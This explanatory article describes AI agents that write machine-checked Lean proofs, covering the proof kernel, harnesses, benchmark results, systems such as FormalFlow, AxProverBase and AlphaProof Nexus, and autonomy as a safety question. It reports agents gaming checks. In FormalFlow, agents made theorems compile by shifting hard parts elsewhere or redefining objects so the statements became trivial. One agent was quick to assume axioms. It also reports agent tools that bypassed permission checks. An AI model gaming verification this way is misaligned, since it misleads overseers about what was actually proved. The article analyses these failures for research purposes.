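# AI agents that write formal proofs, and how much autonomy the work requires

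## Formal proofs, proof agents and the question of autonomy

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code, and which checks every step. This used to be slow work for specialists. Teams spent years on machine-checked proofs of the Four Color Theorem and the Kepler conjecture, and few other results got the same treatment. In 2026, language models wrote the largest machine-checked proofs to date, including a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. The models work as agents that edit files, run the checker, read the error messages and try again, sometimes for hours and often in large teams.

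Formalization means rewriting a mathematical statement or proof so that a proof assistant can check it. Most of the recent work uses Lean, a proof assistant and programming language that Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013.

### One small theorem in Lean

Take the fact that if *p* and *q* both hold, then *q* and *p* both hold. In Lean it looks like this, with the proof still missing:

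```lean
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  sorry
```

The first line names the theorem and declares that `p` and `q` are propositions. The statement is between the colon and the `:=`, with `∧` for "and" and `→` for "implies". Everything after the `:=` is the proof, which here is `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean still compiles the file but prints a warning. Internally, it replaces `sorry` with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which, as the Lean manual notes, can prove anything.

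A mathematician can use `sorry` to set down the outline of a long argument and fill in the proofs later. But Lean's editor shows check marks beside a proved theorem even when another theorem it relies on still contains a `sorry`. To detect this, the user has to check the full list of axioms behind the theorem. A finished development contains no `sorry`, and the list normally shows only Lean's three standard axioms.

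Here is the finished proof:

```lean
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

A proof of `p ∧ q` is a pair, consisting of a proof `hp` of `p` and a proof `hq` of `q`. The proof of the implication is a function that takes this pair and returns it in the opposite order. Every expression in Lean has a type, as in many programming languages, and a statement is simply a type whose members are its proofs. Checking a proof therefore comes down to the kind of check that stops a programmer from passing text to a function that expects a number. Suppose the writer forgets to swap and returns `⟨hp, hq⟩`. Lean expects a proof of `q` in first place, finds a proof of `p`, and reports a type mismatch. (Lean's front end catches this particular slip early, but the kernel would reject the term too.)

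The kernel is the small core of Lean that checks whether a proof is valid. Lean also includes a much larger body of software outside the kernel, including tactics, which are commands that build proofs automatically. One tactic, `grind`, proves the theorem above in a single word. But every tactic has to give the kernel a fully spelled-out proof, so, as Lean's developers point out, a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system. *What is the kernel?*, an online guide for people who want to write their own Lean checker, connects this design with the "de Bruijn criterion", which says that trusting a proof requires trusting only the small program that checks it, regardless of how the proof was found. Likewise, a language model's failed attempts to write a proof do no harm as long as the kernel is sound.

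The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. If the writer had typed `p ∧ q → p ∧ q` by mistake, the kernel would have accepted a trivial proof of it. A formal statement that means the same as its informal original is called faithful. A mistake like this is easy to spot in a one-line theorem, but the statement of a research theorem may rest on dozens of definitions, any of which could contain a similar mistake. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, therefore advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements, which takes far less time than learning to write proofs. Their group practised with a game in which a language model supplied two Lean versions of the same theorem and the players had to find the subtle error planted in one of them.

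Lean's developers make the same distinction between having a valid proof and knowing what the theorem says. They also separate honest proof attempts from malicious ones. They group unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones, for which they recommend stricter checks than the editor's check marks.

### Why a large formalization is a software project

A hundred-page proof in Lean has to be organized like any large program. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal et al., 2026) describes a formalization project as a code repository that has to build without errors and whose target statements somebody has to verify. Each file imports others, and many proofs share a few definitions, so changing one definition can break proofs in every file that depends on it. The build then fails until someone repairs them.

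Projects import Mathlib, Lean's main community library of formalized mathematics, which has roughly 2.2 million lines and covers much of the undergraduate curriculum and some graduate topics. Slides that Groupe Calcul (2026), a French scientific-computing network, put online in June describe its coverage of algebra as strong and its coverage of differential geometry as full of large gaps. They conclude that most current research needs a prohibitive amount of preparatory work before anyone can formalize it. "Prohibitive" now looks too strong, because by September agents had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in about 13 million lines, some six times the size of Mathlib. But a person or an agent still has to do the preparatory work.

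Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, built a system called FormalFlow to formalize a theorem from quantum complexity theory. The theorem is needed to prove MIP\* = RE, a result about how much a referee can verify by questioning two powerful provers who share quantum entanglement but cannot talk to each other. It establishes that the referee can test whether the provers' answers agree with a single polynomial of low degree. The formalization took 63 days and produced 126,367 lines of Lean in 337 files, all written by agents. Mathlib lacked several of the foundations, including a way to measure the distance between two quantum measurements and a duality theorem from optimization, so the agents had to formalize those too.

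The project went wrong halfway through. At first the agents filled in placeholders one at a time, and a task counted as finished when its theorem compiled. By 29 April only the main theorem still contained an explicit `sorry`, but 114 of the 283 declarations in the plan were not fully formalized. Agents had made individual theorems compile by moving the hard part elsewhere. One lemma assumed the existence of the object it was supposed to construct. In another case, the paper proves that two expressions for an operator are equal, but an agent had defined the operator as the second expression, so the equality held by definition. Lu and colleagues call this statement drift. When they made the agents restore the paper's statements, the number of placeholders rose from one to ten, and the last one was closed on 23 May. On this evidence, a falling `sorry` count is a poor measure of progress when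 agents can change the statements.

Sometimes the error was in the paper itself. The published theorem allowed a parameter *k* to be zero, which the proof cannot handle, and the condition *k* ≥ 400*md* was misprinted as *k* ≥ *md*. When an agent cannot prove a lemma, the proof may be hard, a definition may be badly chosen or the claim may be false, and the agent has to work out which. In FormalFlow, the agents wrote up each suspected discrepancy and human supervisors decided what to do about it.

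A sound library helps with later work. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, gave their system a finished formalization of one problem about sets of integers and asked it for two related results. The system reused all 59 entries of the old plan unchanged and added 145 new ones. But Patel, Arturi and colleagues (2026), in *Lea*, report that another LeanMarathon run, on a topic for which Mathlib had no theory, ended with a file that passed every structural check but established nothing mathematically.

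### Provers, agents, harnesses and sessions

A single-shot prover is a model that outputs a whole proof in one attempt, without feedback. Because any one attempt may fail, the usual remedy is to sample many and use the kernel to check which ones work. This can be enough for a short, self-contained theorem, but it offers no obvious way to handle a repository that does not yet have the needed definition.

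A proof agent is a language model that runs in a loop, editing files, calling tools such as the Lean compiler, and acting on the results. The word "agentic" can suggest more autonomy than it should here. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses it for any workflow that keeps state between model or tool calls and chooses the next operation. According to the survey, the model may have learned how to choose, or the surrounding software may dictate the choice. The kernel checks the proof in the same way in both cases.

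The software surrounding the model, called the harness, gives it tools and memory, assigns tasks and runs checks. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoformBot, a system built to turn textbooks into Lean. It coordinates thousands of agents using version control and a scheduler that follows the dependency graph, the record of which theorems rely on which others. A harness can also have agents check one another's work. *Numina Fuse* (2026) describes another such system, whose developers gave its reviewer agents more to do after finding errors in one of their own formalizations. One reviewer now looks for counterexamples and for hypotheses that nothing can satisfy, since a theorem with impossible hypotheses is true but worthless. Another compares each Lean statement with the plan.

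A session is one continuous run of one agent, from its starting prompt to its stop. In Numina Fuse, it is a single process of Claude Code or Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, with its own instructions, role, tools and permissions. A FormalFlow project spans multiple sessions, each of which starts with no memory of the earlier ones, so the project's memory is kept in the repository. The agent has standing instructions to read the relevant passage of the paper, then the plan, then the Lean files, along with notes from previous sessions. It works on one assigned theorem, and if it goes idle, an automatic prompt sends it back to the task. The session ends when the theorem compiles with no `sorry` and no unapproved axiom, or when the budget runs out and the problem goes to a human.

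### Four things that "autonomy" can mean

People call all of these systems autonomous, and the word covers at least four properties that can vary separately.

Total run length is the easiest measure to report and probably the least informative. FormalFlow's first theorem took 63 days. A second theorem from the same body of work, done with newer models, took 298.5 hours, or about twelve and a half days, and came to a similar number of lines. These times depend on the size of the theorem, the number of agents working in parallel and the speed of the machines. A simple script can also extend a run indefinitely by launching new agents.

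The length of one agent's session is better evidence about the model than the length of the whole project, because within a session the model itself has to keep track of what it is doing. The two can differ greatly. Gloeckle and colleagues formalized a graduate textbook in a week, but the work was split across about 30,000 agent runs that averaged around 55 turns each, where a turn is one step of the exchange between the model and its tools.

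Agents also differ in how freely they can choose subgoals and definitions. An agent that receives a fixed statement and fills in its proof has very little of this freedom. FormalFlow's orchestrator, the agent in charge of planning, had a good deal of it. Humans set the milestones, but the orchestrator split broad claims into intermediate lemmas and added steps that the paper had left out. Lea, the system of Patel and colleagues, gives more of this control to the mathematician. In their test case, a mathematician sketched a proof about partitions, the ways of writing a whole number as a sum, in a few chat messages. The agents then wrote the whole development in 38 runs of sub-agents. The mathematician sent 28 messages in all, mostly to approve a definition or an approach that the agent had proposed, and had to make one substantive correction, after a sub-agent proved a trivial restatement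 of an earlier lemma instead of the target. So agents can do nearly all the proving while a person keeps a veto over the plan. Many mathematicians seem to want this arrangement. In a survey that Patel and colleagues cite, two thirds of respondents wanted to keep strategic control and delegate the mechanical work.

An agent's access to tools determines what it can affect outside its own text. Gloeckle and colleagues let their agents edit files, run Lean, search Mathlib and use a short list of shell commands, but gave them no internet access and let them write only to their own branch of the repository. Such limits take some effort to enforce. The Numina Fuse team found that some of the coding agents' built-in tools bypassed its permission check, and that sub-agents launched by an agent did not inherit the check, so Fuse now launches every sub-agent itself. A short session with a shell and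 an open network connection may well be a greater security risk than a long session with only a compiler.

### Proofs as a basis for trusting AI

These distinctions matter because some researchers want to rest the safety of AI systems on formal proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines guaranteed-safe AI as having three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it, and a safety specification describes, also in mathematical terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Trust then rests on the checked proof and the two descriptions, so the AI that wrote the proof doesn't need to be honest or even competent.

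The proofs will probably be long. A test for two imaginary provers took 126,367 lines, and a theorem about a capable AI system acting in the physical world could easily need more. If single-shot provers, or agents that a harness keeps to small fixed tasks, can write such proofs, developers can get them from systems that do little else. But the proofs may require agents with long-horizon autonomy, meaning agents that can pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own subgoals and recover from errors with little human direction. This autonomy is a safety concern because an AI system that has it can also pursue goals its developers did not intend. A plan that needs such agents to write its proofs would have to use them before it had any proofs to rely on. Whether a plan needs them depends on which of these four properties the hardest proofs require, and how much of each.

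## From single attempts to agents that use the compiler

A single-shot prover gets no feedback, so the only way to improve its chance of success is to run it again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Researchers call this chance, averaged over a benchmark, pass@*k*. When *p* is 10%, the chance is 65% with ten attempts and over 99% with fifty. When *p* is 0.1%, fifty attempts raise it to only about 5%.

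### Keeping the lemmas that work

*p* falls quickly as proofs get longer. Suppose a theorem needs five lemmas and a prover gets each one right half the time. A whole-proof attempt succeeds only if all five are right, which takes 32 attempts on average. Even 32 attempts fail 36% of the time, and a 95% chance of success takes 95 attempts. If the prover instead submits one lemma at a time and keeps each one that Lean accepts, each lemma takes two tries on average. The theorem then takes about 10 lemma attempts, compared with 160 in the 32 whole proofs. With twenty lemmas, it takes about 40 lemma attempts, compared with roughly a million whole-proof attempts.

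The example optimistically assumes that the prover starts with a correct plan. Real plans contain false lemmas, for which *p* is zero and retries don't help. They also contain lemmas that need an idea the model never produces.

Keeping lemmas saves more work when a proof uses the same one repeatedly. If a theorem uses a lemma twice, the proof of that lemma uses another lemma twice, and so on for *n* levels, then writing everything out in full produces 2ⁿ copies of the argument at the bottom. *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) connects this with an old result in logic that removing the lemmas from a proof can make it enormously longer. In *Exponential Sample Complexity Separation between Flat and Hierarchical Agentic Theorem Provers*, Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026) worked out how this affects models that learn from successful proofs. They compared a learner that trains on proofs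 with every lemma written out in place with one that learns which pieces a proof shares and solves each piece once. They derived how many training proofs are enough for each learner, and the number for the second can be exponentially smaller. They didn't show that the first learner needs as many proofs as its number, only that this many are enough.

A failed attempt also contains information that independent sampling does not use. *Compile to Compress* (2026) describes a single-shot prover as drawing every proof from one probability distribution, which depends only on the problem. When a prover revises its work, the distribution for the next proof also depends on the failed proof and the compiler's error message. The formula for *k* attempts then no longer applies, because *p* changes between attempts. If the model makes good use of the message, *p* rises.

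### Trained provers

Until recently, general-purpose language models wrote Lean badly, so research groups trained specialized models. Some of these used tree search, in which the model suggests one tactic, Lean returns the remaining goals, and a search algorithm decides which partial proof to extend. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-known example. Others wrote the whole proof at once, and their developers generated many attempts at each theorem.

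The usual benchmark was PutnamBench, a set of 672 Lean problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition in North America. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its leaderboard from January 2026. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved 47 problems with 1,024 attempts at each. Goedel-Prover-V2, which was trained to use compiler messages to correct its proofs, had solved 86 with 184 attempts at each. Hilbert had solved 462 by combining a general model with a trained Lean prover. When a direct proof failed, it wrote an outline, tried to prove each step separately, and split up any step it still couldn't prove.

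The agent loop is older than these results. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) recounts that COPRA had already put a general-purpose model in a loop with proof states, error messages and backtracking. Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, COPRA solved one PutnamBench problem, no more than GPT-4o solved in ten attempts without the loop. GPT-5 later solved 28 in a simple ten-turn loop. The loop evidently needs a model that can act on the compiler's feedback.

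### Seed-Prover 1.5: training on contact with Lean

Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) argued in *Seed-Prover 1.5* that tree-search provers consult Lean too often and whole-proof provers too rarely. Their model, built at ByteDance, consults Lean once per lemma. It reasons in ordinary language, writes a lemma and sends it to Lean. If the lemma compiles, the harness keeps it in the model's context, and later steps can use it without writing it out again. Lemmas were kept the same way in the five-lemma example, but here the model also has to invent them.

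The model has tools to check a lemma, search Mathlib for theorems close in meaning to a query, and run Python, for instance to test a guess on numbers before trying to prove it. One run can use up to 28 tool calls and 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). When a run fails, the model can summarize what it learned and start a new run from the summary.

ByteDance trained this behavior with reinforcement learning. The model works on a problem with its tools and receives a reward of 1 if Lean accepts a complete proof and −1 if not. Training then makes the successful sequences of actions more likely. The intermediate steps receive no separate reward. The team dropped problems that the starting model solved easily or could not solve with any prompt.

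Over more than 1,000 training steps, the success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, and scores on a sample of PutnamBench also rose. The average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10, and the average run shrank from 28,000 tokens to 17,000. The model relied less on the compiler as it improved, presumably because it had learned some of what it used to get from the compiler and the search tool. It still searched when the material called for it, about ten times per run on a set of graduate algebra problems but only once or twice on Putnam problems. Runs longer than 32,000 tokens still tended to fail.

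For hard theorems, this prover is one part of a larger workflow. First, a model that specializes in ordinary mathematical prose writes a proof as a series of lemmas. A second model turns that proof into a Lean outline, with each lemma's proof left as `sorry`. The prover then tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it disproves one, the outline goes back for revision. If it can do neither, the lemma gets its own prose proof and outline. If the splitting reaches its depth limit, the system starts again with the lemmas it has already proved. The team also trained the outlining model, rewarding it only for outlines that compiled, contained at least three lemmas and passed a language model's review. The review checks for false lemmas, including ones that fail for reasons specific to Lean, where dividing by zero gives zero and a divergent sum can also equal zero.

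The prover alone solved 359 of the 660 PutnamBench problems that the team used. The full workflow solved 580, with a budget per problem equivalent to ten days on one Nvidia H20 chip. It also solved 11 of the 12 problems from the December 2025 Putnam within nine hours, and 15 from a collection of research problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Chen and colleagues describe those 15 as relatively simple, and they did not count others that a faulty formalization had made easier. The prover had little autonomy, because the workflow fixed the order of work and the prover's runs stopped at 28 tool calls.

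### A minimal agent, one step at a time

Requena and colleagues at Axiomatic AI, a company in Barcelona, built an agent called AxProverBase to find out how much machinery a general-purpose model needs around it if it can now write decent Lean. They started with a bare model and added one component at a time.

The finished agent works in a cycle. A language model receives the theorem, the file around it and some notes from earlier attempts. It may make one round of searches, of Mathlib or the web, before it proposes a proof. The harness compiles the proof and returns any errors to the model. If the proof compiles but contains a `sorry`, the harness reports the goal that remains at that point, so the model can leave gaps on purpose to see what it has to prove. For instance, if it starts a proof that *n* + 0 = *n* by induction and leaves both cases open, the harness reports the goals 0 + 0 =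 0 and (*n* + 1) + 0 = *n* + 1.

When a proof compiles without gaps or new axioms, a second language model checks that the theorem's statement is unchanged and looks for tricks that get past the compiler. This seems a sensible precaution, since the prompt tells the proving model never to give up and that it can prove anything it receives. If the proof fails at either stage, the proving model records what it learned in its notes, discards the rest of the transcript, and starts again.

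Much of what these agents learn from the compiler concerns small steps that are obvious to a person, such as regrouping terms. One of the team's worked examples is the claim that if *ab* = −*ba* then (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*². The cross terms cancel, but Lean represents the expansion as (*aa* + *ab*) + (*ba* + *bb*), so the proof has to group *ab* with *ba* before it can apply the hypothesis. After an earlier attempt failed to compile, the agent worked through the regrouping step by step, and its next proof passed both checks.

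The team tested the components on 100 random PutnamBench problems, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Feedback helped most, even when the model saw only its most recent attempt and the errors in it. Memory came second. When the agent kept notes, it proved about 7% more theorems than when it saw its last five attempts in full, at 20% lower cost. Search tools helped least. Compared with the version that had only feedback, the full system made 53% fewer errors from nonexistent names and 26% fewer syntax errors, but about as many attempts ended with a goal still open. The agent was spending less of its budget on names and syntax and more on the proof.

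In *ShannonProver* (2026), a study of cryptographic proofs, the agent made mistakes about as often when it had richer information about the state of the proof, but it used far less of its budget recovering from them.

Repeated single attempts did badly in comparison. For every model that Requena and colleagues tried, twenty independent attempts solved only about 5% of the 100 problems. More attempts added little because the successes were mostly on easier problems, and the chance of proving a hard one was close to zero. A round of the agent's cycle costs more than a single attempt, since it includes notes and perhaps a search, but the team found iteration more cost-effective. In another group's results on LeanCat, a set of category theory problems, Claude Opus 4.5 alone solved 12% in four attempts, while AxProverBase solved 59% running the same model for up to 50 rounds.

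The table gives the percentage of problems solved. FATE is a set of algebra problems in three tiers. Goedel-Prover-V2 had 184 attempts at each Putnam problem, 64 at each FATE problem and 32 at each LeanCat problem.

| Benchmark | Goedel-Prover-V2 | Seed-Prover 1.5, prover alone | Seed-Prover 1.5, full workflow | AxProverBase with Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 13.0 | 54.4 | 87.9 | 54.7 |
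| FATE-M (easiest) | 48.7 | – | – | 98.0 |
| FATE-H (graduate) | 2.0 | 57 | 80 | 66.0 |
| FATE-X (PhD exams and beyond) | 0.0 | 10 | 33 | 24.0 |
| LeanCat | 5.0 | – | – | 59.0 |

With no Lean proof training beyond its base model's, the simple loop matched ByteDance's trained prover on PutnamBench and beat it on the two harder algebra sets. It lost to the full workflow, whose outlines and recursive splitting were clearly worth adding. AxProverBase cost an average of $12.60 per problem across the five benchmarks, including failures. On PutnamBench it came close to Hilbert's score for a single run, which the paper mostly gives as 55.9% (one passage has 45.9%). Its maximum was 4.2 million tokens per problem, compared with Hilbert's 1.9 billion.

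The PutnamBench score partly measures how well the agent translates known solutions into Lean, because it could search the web, where solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find. Allowing the search is a fair choice for a practical tool, and the team did so because it regards writing Lean that compiles as the real bottleneck.

### Lean tool servers and library search

AxProverBase sends a whole file to the compiler and waits for the result. A person working in Lean gets much more feedback, because the editor shows the goal at the cursor and marks errors as they type, using a background program called a language server. Lean-LSP-MCP, by Oliver Dressler, gives agents access to the same program through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which models call outside tools. An agent can ask for the goal at any line, run a snippet without changing the main file, or try several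 tactics at one point and compare what each leaves to prove.

Agents also have to search the Mathlib library, which contains over 250,000 theorems. An agent that gets a theorem's name slightly wrong wastes a compilation. Loogle, one of the older search tools, requires queries in a strict format. Newer tools accept ordinary language and retrieve theorems by meaning.

In *AXLE*, Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026) describe a server that the company Axiom Math built for its own provers and opened to the public. It has handled more than 500 million requests. Several of its 14 tools automate the work of managing lemmas. One finds each `sorry` in a partial proof, turns the goal at that point into a separate lemma with all the hypotheses it needs, and can rewrite the original proof to call that lemma. After agents prove the lemmas separately, another tool merges the pieces into one file, puts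 them in order, removes duplicates and renames anything that clashes.

AXLE also separates compiling a file from verifying it. A file can compile while containing a `sorry`, a new axiom or a weaker version of the theorem. The verification tool therefore takes the intended statement in a separate file and rejects a proof that does not match it. Strict verification also matters during training, because a model rewarded by a lax check will learn to exploit the gaps. The verification tool usually returns a result in under a second, partly because it leaves out some defenses against deliberately hostile code.

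### Numina-Lean-Agent: a coding agent as the prover

In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) connected Claude Code, a general coding agent, to a set of mathematical tools instead of building a custom loop. They didn't train any model. Claude Code decides which tool to use and when.

Lean-LSP-MCP connects Claude Code to Lean. LeanDex, which the team built, searches Mathlib and other Lean libraries from a description in ordinary language. A third tool, the informal prover, writes solutions in mathematical prose. One copy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes a solution and another criticizes it, for up to 20 rounds. A solution passes only if the critic accepts it in three separate readings. The last tool, a "discussion partner", lets Claude Code describe where it is stuck and ask another language model for ideas.

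With Claude Opus 4.5 as its base model, the agent solved all 12 problems of the December 2025 Putnam. The team used ByteDance's Lean statements, switched off internet search and ran everything in sequence. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, so its training data cannot have included the problems. Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 11 and Harmonic's Aristotle had solved 10. Axiom Math's prover also solved all 12. According to the company's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, it solved eight by the end of the competition and the other four in the following days.

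Without the informal prover, the agent solved four of the 12 problems (A1, A2, A4 and B3). With it, the agent solved 11. Most of the gain therefore came from a second model that worked out the mathematics in prose, and the perfect score was the result of a combination of models, not Opus 4.5 alone. The team also tested the effect of repeated criticism and revision on one problem, B4. Ten prose solutions that Gemini wrote independently did not lead to a formal proof, but five rounds of criticism and revision did. This agrees with the result for Lean code in AxProverBase, although it comes from a single problem.

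The last problem, A5, is to find the pattern of rises and falls that the largest number of permutations share. The answer is the alternating pattern, but the agent kept getting stuck on the lemma that establishes this. Liu and colleagues suspected that its context had grown too long, because they had noticed that the model followed instructions less well in very long conversations. They gave the lemma to a subagent with a fresh context, which asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for a hint, tried to formalize it, and repeated this until the lemma compiled. The whole problem took 34 hours and cost around $1,000, compared with a typical budget of about $50.

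On the Lean community's chat forum, the mathematician Joseph Myers asked whether people had set the budgets and introduced the subagent after watching earlier attempts fail. He would call that a collaboration, not an AI solution. Liu (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*, replied that the team had only added up the costs afterwards, and that the agent had decided on its own to separate the subgoal and open a new file for it. But the paper says that "we" adopted a subagent strategy after several failed experiments, and it describes allocating larger budgets to the hard problems. The safest conclusion is that the agent wrote all 12 proofs and that people had some part in organizing the work on the hardest one.

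There is better evidence that long conversations hurt. Jain, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LEVER*, compared two ways of organizing a proof agent around the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 80 hard but tractable PutnamBench problems. One agent, then at the top of the leaderboard, keeps everything in a single conversation. LEVER splits the theorem into subgoals, works on each in a short conversation of its own, and estimates the cost of the open subgoals to decide which plan to pursue. Within a budget of $3 per problem, LEVER solved 96.3% at an average cost of $0.95, and the single conversation solved 80.0% at $1.44. (These prices assume that both agents get the same discount for text the model has recently read. At the prices actually paid, the gap was narrower: 96% against 86%, with a 16% saving.)

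That is a much smaller advantage than in the five-lemma example, because the agent with one long conversation also keeps its proved lemmas and doesn't start over after each mistake. Its disadvantage is rereading, which brings it to 42 million input tokens per problem, against 18 million for LEVER. Splitting can also go too far. DeepSeek's model tended to break up even simple problems, so the researchers made LEVER directly prove goals that looked easy.

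### What the people did in the Brascamp–Lieb formalization

Competition problems come with a finished statement and need few new definitions. The Numina team tried the agent on research by using it to formalize *Effective Brascamp–Lieb Inequalities*, a preprint from November 2025. Brascamp–Lieb inequalities bound the integral of a product of functions, each of which depends only on a linear projection of the variable of integration. The preprint gives explicit bounds for a version of these inequalities.

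The agent worked with two people, a Lean expert and Weikun He, who is an author of both the preprint and the Numina paper. Together they produced more than 8,000 lines of Lean in under two weeks of intermittent work. According to Liu, the agent wrote over 90% of the code. It also introduced about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems on its own initiative.

The work followed a blueprint, a document that lists the definitions and lemmas and their dependencies, which determine the order of proof. The team had found that when Claude Code went straight for the final theorem, it often chose an awkward formulation and got stuck with it. The agent revised the blueprint whenever Lean exposed a step that was wrong, vague or too big, and it sometimes asked Gemini for another way to split a lemma.

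The human experts guided the agent by writing hints and editing the blueprint. The team also chose whether to give it a small gap in a well-structured proof or the entire proof of a lemma. The agent filled the small gaps well, but its proofs of whole lemmas were long and untidy, and the experts were still simplifying the code when the paper came out. In one case the agent failed completely because of a conversion between Lean's types for real numbers and nonnegative real numbers, a step a mathematician would hardly notice. It finished that proof only after a change to the workflow that dealt with the conversions in advance. The 90% figure measures who typed the code and is little help in judging who directed the work, because the paper doesn't count the hints or the edits.

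The agent sometimes changed the statements themselves. In one lemma, about the degenerate case of a zero-dimensional space, it decided that the inequality could fail and added the hypothesis that a certain parameter equals zero. Liu and colleagues present this ability as an advance on earlier provers, which could only try to prove a doubtful statement and its negation side by side. Changing a statement helps when the draft is wrong, but the same freedom led to statement drift in FormalFlow. Here, a coauthor of the theorem was available to judge the changes.

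The outcome can be worse without such a person. Eric Wieser, a Lean user who tried the public demo on a small theorem, reported that the agent seemed quick to give up and assume an axiom. He suspected that the theorem was false as stated, and Myers confirmed it. The theorem was false because Mathlib's version of Hausdorff measure, a way of assigning lengths, areas and volumes to sets, differs from ordinary volume by a constant factor.

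### What changes when the prover is a general coding agent

Developers have to retrain a trained prover to improve it, but if they use a general model, they can replace it with a newer one and leave the harness alone. This also makes it easy to compare models. Requena and colleagues put several into AxProverBase and found that the two Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the two Gemini 3 models, although all four had scored about the same in single attempts. Much of the difference came from failed imports. In 56% of the failed attempts by Gemini 3 Flash, and 33% of those by Gemini 3 Pro, the first error was an import of a file that Lean couldn't find, often because the model had learned an older version of the library. For the Claude models the figure was about 1% or less. ProofBench, which Epoch AI tracks, now ranks general models this way, giving each the same search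 and coding tools for up to 40 turns per problem.

PutnamBench has little left to measure, since Aleph Prover had solved all 672 of its problems by 25 August 2026. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* page gives an average of about six hours and $74 per problem. As of early 2026, the company had not published a detailed account of how the system works, so its results don't show whether trained or general models are the better choice.

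When the Numina team announced its agent as open source, the mathematician Patrick Massot asked what that could mean for a system that depends on Claude, Gemini and GPT. Another forum member answered that the term normally covers only the repository's own code. A group that wants to repeat the result therefore depends on the companies that run those models to keep the same versions available.

The other change is that provers can now do more than write proofs. Seed-Prover's model can submit a lemma, search Mathlib and run Python. Claude Code can do anything a programmer can do in a repository, which is why the Numina agent could rewrite a blueprint, correct a statement and open a new file for a difficult lemma. In *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean and Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code wrote a compiler, the tests for it and Lean proofs about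 it. It worked from plans that it drafted and revised at the author's prompting, and it often fixed bugs with little or no supervision. It spent nearly all of its working time finding the proofs.

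## AlphaProof Nexus on open problems

In May 2026 a team at Google DeepMind published the first large trial of proof agents on open problems, which, unlike Putnam problems, have no known solutions. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a framework in which the team built four agents. The most complex agent solved nine of 353 problems connected with Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. The team later tried the simplest agent on those nine Erdős problems, and it also solved all of them, though it cost more on the hardest ones.

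### Four agents

Each agent starts from a Lean file with `sorry` in place of the main proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues call a file that compiles but has gaps a "proof sketch". Markers in the file show what the agent may change. In some places it can write lemmas, definitions and proof steps, and in others it can only fill in a value, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question.

The basic agent, A, is a set of subagents that work independently on the same problem. Each subagent works in episodes, during which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons about the problem, edits the sketch with a search-and-replace tool, reads Lean's error messages and edits again. If gaps remain at the end of an episode, the subagent writes what it has learned into the file as a comment. The next episode starts from that file, with no other memory of the last one. The harness discards any episode whose final file doesn't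 compile. The prompt includes an instruction to make maximum effort, as if there were no next session. It also includes the story of George Dantzig, who solved two famous open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.

Agent B can also call AlphaProof, the tree-search prover that DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also has a more compute-intensive mode that does further reinforcement learning during the attempt, but AlphaProof Nexus uses only the tree search. A subagent can send AlphaProof any gap in a sketch and gets back a proof, a disproof or a failure message. The harness inserts proofs into the sketch and adds disproofs and failure messages to the subagent's prompt.

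Agent C does not use AlphaProof, and its subagents share their sketches in a common pool from which new episodes start. The idea comes from AlphaEvolve, an earlier DeepMind system that improves computer programs by repeatedly modifying good ones. AlphaEvolve needs a numerical score for each program, but a Lean proof is either complete or not, so every unfinished sketch would score the same. The team therefore had a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, rank sketches against each other, and converted the rankings into Elo ratings like those used in chess. The raters are told to prioritize the overall strategy and to accept gaps in routine technical steps, but not in the main idea of the proof.

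If ratings alone decided, every subagent would start from the same few sketches. The harness therefore takes the 64 top-rated sketches and scores each one as

*q* + *c* · √*N* / (*v* + 1)

Here *q* is the sketch's rated quality, *v* is the number of times subagents have started from it, and *N* is the total number of these visits across all sketches. The constant *c*, which the team set to 0.2, controls the balance between the two terms. The first term favors highly rated sketches, and the second favors rarely visited ones. After 100 total visits, the second term adds 2 to the score of an unvisited sketch but only 0.2 to the score of one with nine visits. The second term also grows with *N*, so a neglected sketch's score rises until a subagent starts from it. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero used a similar rule to decide which moves to explore.

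Agent D has both AlphaProof and the shared pool, and normally runs ten subagents at once.

### Nine Erdős problems

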